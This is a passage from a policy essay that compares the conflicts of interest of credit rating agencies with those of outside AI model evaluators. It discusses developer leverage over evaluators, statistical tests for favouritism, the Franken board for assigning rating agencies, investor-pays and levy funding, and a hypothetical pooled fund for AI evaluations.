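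A developer's threat to leave an evaluator is stronger than a bank's threat to leave a rating agency was. A bank that dropped S&P from a commercial mortgage deal still had to hire another agency, and at least one from the big three. A developer that dislikes a private evaluator's terms can hire a different one, offer a shorter test or release the model without an outside test. Raters in the Göttingen experiment faced a similar threat.

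Public promises reduce this freedom somewhat. OpenAI said its November agreements fulfilled commitments under a White House accord, so it would now have to explain itself if it sent the evaluators away. But it could still offer less access than Altman had promised, and Mowshowitz's criticism did not broaden the agreements.

### Why evaluators may be harder to capture than rating agencies

The strongest protection is that METR and the government institutes have no fees to lose. S&P's staff worried about losing deals to Moody's and Fitch, whereas METR's donors fund it whether or not OpenAI likes its reports. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in each report any conflict it could not remove.

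Critics doubt that donors make evaluators neutral, but they disagree about the likely bias. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. A donor from that movement might welcome alarming results, while a donor with shares in a developer might prefer reassuring ones.

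Public money frees government testers such as the US centre from dependence on developers' fees, but a government may have its own reasons to go easy on a national company or to punish one it dislikes. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

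A developer can also find it harder to influence several evaluators than one. OpenAI reported that the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Irregular (then Pattern Labs) all worked on its models around the time of o3. If one had softened its findings, another might have contradicted it. But evaluators can check each other this way only when they test the same thing. In OpenAI's November agreements each evaluator has its own focus, so the others may not catch its errors.

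Evaluators have also published findings that developers would rather not see, such as the weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it saw the full text and could tell readers whether the public version hid anything important. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. Publishing methods also helps, because other researchers can then repeat a test on the released model, though not on earlier versions that only the developer holds.

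### How researchers could look for favours

These cases show that developers can influence what evaluators see and publish, but not that any evaluator gave an important client a better result than it would have given another client for an equally dangerous model. To show such favoritism, researchers would need the kind of evidence that Efing and Hau, and later Baghai and Becker, assembled, in which two raters judged the same thing but did different amounts of business with the client.

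Suppose two evaluators, North and South, score models for danger on a scale from 0 to 100. North earns large fees from developer A and nothing from developer B, and the reverse is true of South.

| | North's score | South's score | North minus South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| B's model | 30 | 24 | +6 |

Each evaluator is more lenient towards its own client than the other evaluator is. If North were just more lenient overall, it would score both models lower than South by about the same amount. The average of the two differences between North's and South's scores, −1, is North's general leniency. If both evaluators favour their clients equally, the estimated favour is half the gap between the two differences, or 7 points.

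Results from two models can't show that an evaluator favours its client, because honest evaluators also disagree. If honest disagreement typically changed the difference between their scores by 10 points, researchers would need just over 30 models, divided equally between the two developers, for an 80% chance of detecting a favour of 5 points. Five developers that each released three major models a year would take more than two years to produce that many, and both evaluators would have to test every model for the same danger.

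Researchers would also need dated records of the fees, the value of free tokens, the length of each test and the access allowed. The dates would help show whether a good result came before or after the evaluator got the business, which the rating studies could not fully settle. Apollo's change to a for-profit company offers one possible comparison. If fees became more important to Apollo after January 2026, researchers could check whether its judgements became milder relative to those of METR or the UK institute on the same models.

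Evaluators often report in words, so scores alone would miss much of the influence. METR prepared a private report for each participant in its pilot before it wrote the public one. An outsider bound to confidentiality could compare such private reports with the published text, count the unfavourable findings left out, and check whether more were left out for developers that gave the evaluator more access or money. Other specialists could judge the same evidence with the developers' names removed.

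Researchers could use failures after release the way the Indian study used defaults. If evaluators don't favor important clients, those clients' models should prove no more dangerous than others with equally reassuring evaluations. Researchers would have to adjust for how widely each model is used, because people have more chances to discover the faults of a popular one.

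## Proposals to take the choice of rater away from the client

A cap on revenue from one client still lets that client choose its rater. In 2010 the US Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have removed this choice for securities built from pools of loans. A board would have picked the first agency to rate each new deal, and the issuer would still have paid the fee. The board was never created. Others have since proposed new ways to pay or appoint AI evaluators, but most of these proposals would leave the choice with the developer.

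### How Franken's board would have worked

The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, from May 2011, reprints the amendment, under which the SEC would have appointed the first board. Most members would have represented investors, with at least one from the issuers, one from the rating agencies and one independent.

Agencies would have applied to the board for approval to rate particular kinds of securities. An issuer that wanted a rating would have had to ask the board, which would have chosen an approved agency by lottery, rotation or a similar method. The board would have been barred from considering the issuer's preference. An agency could have turned down a deal if it explained why in writing, and the board would then have picked another.

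At least once a year, the board would have reviewed how the securities each agency rated had performed and how accurate its ratings were compared with other agencies' ratings. Agencies with better records could have received more deals. The agencies could have set their own fees, within reason, unless the board decided to regulate fees.

Once an issuer had its assigned rating, it could have hired any other agencies it liked, but it would have had to tell the public which rating came from the agency the board picked.

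One clause might have hurt small agencies by letting the board reject agencies that the SEC had exempted from other rules. This might have excluded Kroll and Morningstar while they had exemptions from the ten percent rule. But small agencies had much to gain from assignment, because the big three had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings in structured finance.

### From a Senate vote to a study

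MinnPost (2010) reported that the Senate adopted the amendment by 64 votes to 35. Christopher Dodd, the Democrat in charge of the wider financial reform bill, had said the idea had merit but objected that it needed more study, according to a news report quoted by Daily Kos. Hamilton (2010), in *SRO Envisioned by Senate Bill's Franken Amendment Could Revolutionize Assignment of Credit*, noted that the House bill had no comparable provision.

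The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, replaced the board with a study. It gave the SEC two years to report on whether assignment was feasible. After that, the SEC was to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". If it set one up, it had to use Franken's system unless it found a better one.

The SEC's staff received 32 comment letters, six from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. Franken urged the SEC to adopt his board but said he was open to similar plans. The Financial Services Roundtable, an association of financial companies, told the SEC that assignment was untested and would be costly. SIFMA, which represents securities firms, told the SEC that every way of paying for ratings has its own conflicts of interest.

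The staff published their report in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, it weighed the costs and benefits of three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing rule that helps agencies rate deals without being hired, or finding another way to pay them. The argument for assignment was that an agency would no longer have to please an issuer to be chosen for the first rating, and that a good record could bring it more work. But the staff warned that issuers could still shop for additional ratings, that some agencies might not take part, and that the market might not change much even if most did.

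An assigned rating would still have given investors information they often lack, though the warning about shopping is fair. *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform* (Dayen, 2013) cites a deal linked to a Manhattan skyscraper. Fitch said investors needed more protection and did not rate it, while Moody's and Kroll gave it top grades. If a board had assigned the deal to Fitch, buyers would have seen a stricter grade beside the other two.

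The staff recommended only that the SEC hold a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. According to Dayen, who supported reform, industry participants warned of new conflicts, high costs and market uncertainty. They preferred the existing rule, which gives agencies the issuer has not hired the same data as those it has hired. Dayen reported that none of the agencies that had not been hired had used the data to publish a rating in two years. This is not surprising, since the rule does not provide a fee for doing so.

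The SEC never set up an assignment system. The law left the decision to the SEC, and most participants in the securitisation market opposed the idea, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The Structured Finance Association (2021) still advised strongly against assignment. The instruction to the SEC remains in the U.S. Code, under *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*.

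### What an issuer could still take away

Assignment would have greatly weakened an issuer's threat to leave, but not removed it. In the break-even example, the agency gave in to a client that paid $10 million a year because refusing put $15 million at risk, while a false grade had an expected cost of $10 million. Suppose $7 million of those yearly fees comes from first ratings and $3 million from additional ratings and other services.

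If a board assigns the first ratings, the client can take away only the other $3 million a year. With the same 50% chance that the client leaves for three years, the agency's expected loss from refusing is $4.5 million. That is less than the expected cost of a false grade, so the agency does better to refuse. But if the chance that a false grade is exposed falls from 5% to 2%, as it might in a boom, its expected cost drops to $4 million and the agency again does better to give in.

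Under an assignment system, a large issuer would still have generated more fees than a small one, because fees rise with the volume of securities. But an agency would have received its share of the assigned work no matter how strictly it rated. An issuer could have reduced that income only by selling fewer securities or by financing its loans in a form the system did not cover, a possibility the SEC raised in 2011. The SEC also asked whether the assigned agency should negotiate its fee for monitoring the rating directly with the issuer. That arrangement would have given the issuer another payment to withhold.

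Issuers could also have lobbied the board. They would have had at least one seat on it, and its staff might have hoped to work for them later. The amendment required board members and staff to disclose job talks with a company and stay out of decisions about it.

The agencies would have depended on the board for assignments, and the SEC asked whether an agency might give the grades the board favoured in order to get more of them. A published formula for rotating the work would reduce this danger by leaving the board little discretion to reward or punish an agency, though the board would still decide which agencies were competent.

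### Can a board reward accuracy?

An agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to do it well. To counter this, Franken proposed giving more deals to agencies with better records. This would work slowly for the safest securities, because they rarely default.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a strict agency's AAA securities defaults, compared with one in 100 of a lenient agency's. Even if defaults are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 AAA securities rated by the lenient agency will default. In a housing boom, defaults are rarer and tend to come together later, so the board would learn even less from them.

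White, one of several economists who came up with the idea of assignment in 2009, later described its drawbacks. The board might misjudge which agencies were competent, or discourage new methods by failing to recognise their value. It might become politicised, so that agencies concentrated on pleasing it. It would also have to set fees, like the regulator of a public utility.

Lucas objects that removing an agency's reason to inflate ratings does not give it a reason to make them accurate, or the ability to do so. This is a good argument against expecting too much from having a board assign raters, but a weak one for leaving the choice with issuers. A board could at least stop sending deals to an incompetent agency, while an issuer may prefer to hire such an agency.

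### Making investors pay

If investors paid for ratings, an issuer would have no fee to withhold. The usual objection is that investors who haven't paid can learn the ratings from those who have. White adds that if agencies kept their ratings secret to prevent this, the public would get the information late.

Two proposals try to solve this problem. The SEC took both from a 2010 study by GAO, the auditing office of Congress. In the first, every institution that owns a rated security or relies on its rating would have to pay for the rating, and auditors would check that it had. In the second, the issuer would pay an administrator, and the security's owners would decide every quarter which agencies should get the money. Any agency could rate the security and everyone could see the ratings, but the issuer could not reward a lenient agency.

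A more serious objection is that some investors, such as insurers, want high ratings. Supporters can reply that investors have different interests, because one betting against a security wants a low rating, while one planning to buy it may want an accurate one. This reply works only if an agency has many subscribers. The SEC asked whether a few large financial institutions might supply so much of an agency's subscription income that they could pressure it, as large issuers do.

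As a compromise, Lucas proposes letting agencies keep charging issuers but requiring them to balance that income with sales of research to investors. Investors would buy the research only if it was useful, so agencies would need better analysts. This addresses Lucas's concern about skill, but large issuers could still withdraw their fees.

### Paying from a levy

A levy funds rating agencies from the whole market, so no single issuer decides whether to pay. One proposal in the SEC's 2011 request for comment would fund agencies through charges on the sale of new securities and on later trades. Sellers and buyers would share the charges, and an agency would collect its money over the life of the security.

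Under the levy, someone must still choose the agency. An issuer that keeps this choice can direct the levy's money to a lenient agency almost as easily as its own money, while giving the choice to a board makes the agencies dependent on the board.

A levy by itself also does not reward good work. The SEC asked whether a board should pay half the fee at the start and withhold the rest if the security defaulted. The penalty for an inflated rating would be small. On a $1 billion deal with a fee of 0.04%, the agency would have $200,000 at stake. If the chance of default before it received any of that money were 2%, the expected loss would be $4,000. A board could impose a larger penalty by taking away future assignments.

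### Who would choose an AI evaluator?

The European Union has gone furthest towards taking the choice of evaluator away from AI developers. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it needs to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. The developer neither chooses nor pays these experts. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety. However, the law does not require the Commission to test every model before release.

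Proposals for approved AI auditors mostly let developers choose their own auditor. In 2025 a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced a bill under which the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year. Approval could have kept out incompetent certifiers, but a developer could still have chosen the most lenient approved one. An earlier draft of California's 2025 law on frontier AI would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement.

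The British government decided in September 2025 to start with professional standards for the people who check AI systems, because it thought the field was too young for accrediting whole firms. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI to promote outside audits of frontier developers. AVERI works on audit standards and does not plan to do audits itself.

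Brundage has suggested that insurers could push developers to accept audits. An insurer has a strong reason to want an accurate test because it pays if the system causes harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. However, customers can shop around for insurers too. An insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to look for dangers that would cost far more.

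AI developers have tried a pooled fund, but only for research. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. It gives grants to outside researchers, including some who develop evaluations, but does not assign evaluators to its donors' models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, took over management of the fund in 2025. A fund for assigned evaluations would need managers more independent of the companies that paid into it.

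### Five developers and a common fund

Suppose five developers spend $30 million a year on outside evaluation, in proportion to their size. A pays $10 million, B and C pay $6 million each, and D and E pay $4 million each. Three evaluators, North, South and East, do the work. Under direct contracts, A hires North, B and D hire South, and C and E hire East, so each evaluator earns $10 million.

Now suppose the developers pay the same amounts into a common fund, and a board assigns the tests and pays each evaluator a third of the money. The table shows what the evaluators lose in a year if one developer stops paying.

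| Developer that leaves | Loss under direct contracts | Loss under the common fund |
|---|---|---|
| A | North loses $10 million (100%) | Each loses $3.3 million (33%) |
| B | South loses $6 million (60%) | Each loses $2 million (20%) |
| C | East loses $6 million (60%) | Each loses $2 million (20%) |
| D | South loses $4 million (40%) | Each loses $1.3 million (13%) |
| E | East loses $4 million (40%) | Each loses $1.3 million (13%) |

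The fund's main advantage is that a developer can no longer punish one evaluator by hiring another. With direct contracts, A could move its $10 million from North to South and still have its models tested. Under the fund, A would have to leave the fund entirely to punish North, which is harder to explain to the public.

The fund also makes it easier for North to refuse a favour. Suppose a falsely reassuring report would cost North an expected $3 million, and an honest one carries a 50% chance that A will leave for a year. Under a direct contract, the expected loss from honesty is $5 million, so North gains by giving in. Under the fund, that loss is about $1.7 million, so North does better to refuse. But if A would stay away for three years, the expected loss is $5 million even under the fund, and North again gains by giving in.

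South and East would each lose as much as North because of North's report, so they have a reason to want North to be gentle with A. The board has an even stronger reason, since A supplies a third of its money. The board could give A's next model to a milder evaluator without asking anyone to change a finding. A voluntary fund therefore moves some of the pressure from the evaluators to the board.

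If the board kept a year's spending in reserve, it could pay the evaluators in full for three years after A left, since it would lose $10 million a year in income. It could also require developers to give two years' notice before leaving. Equal contributions of $6 million would cut the loss from A's departure to 20% of income, but D and E would have to pay 50% more.

A compulsory levy would go further, because A would have to pay regardless of what the evaluators found. A could still lobby for a lower levy or a friendlier board. Unless the law also required access, A could pay its full share and still refuse to let anyone test its unreleased models.
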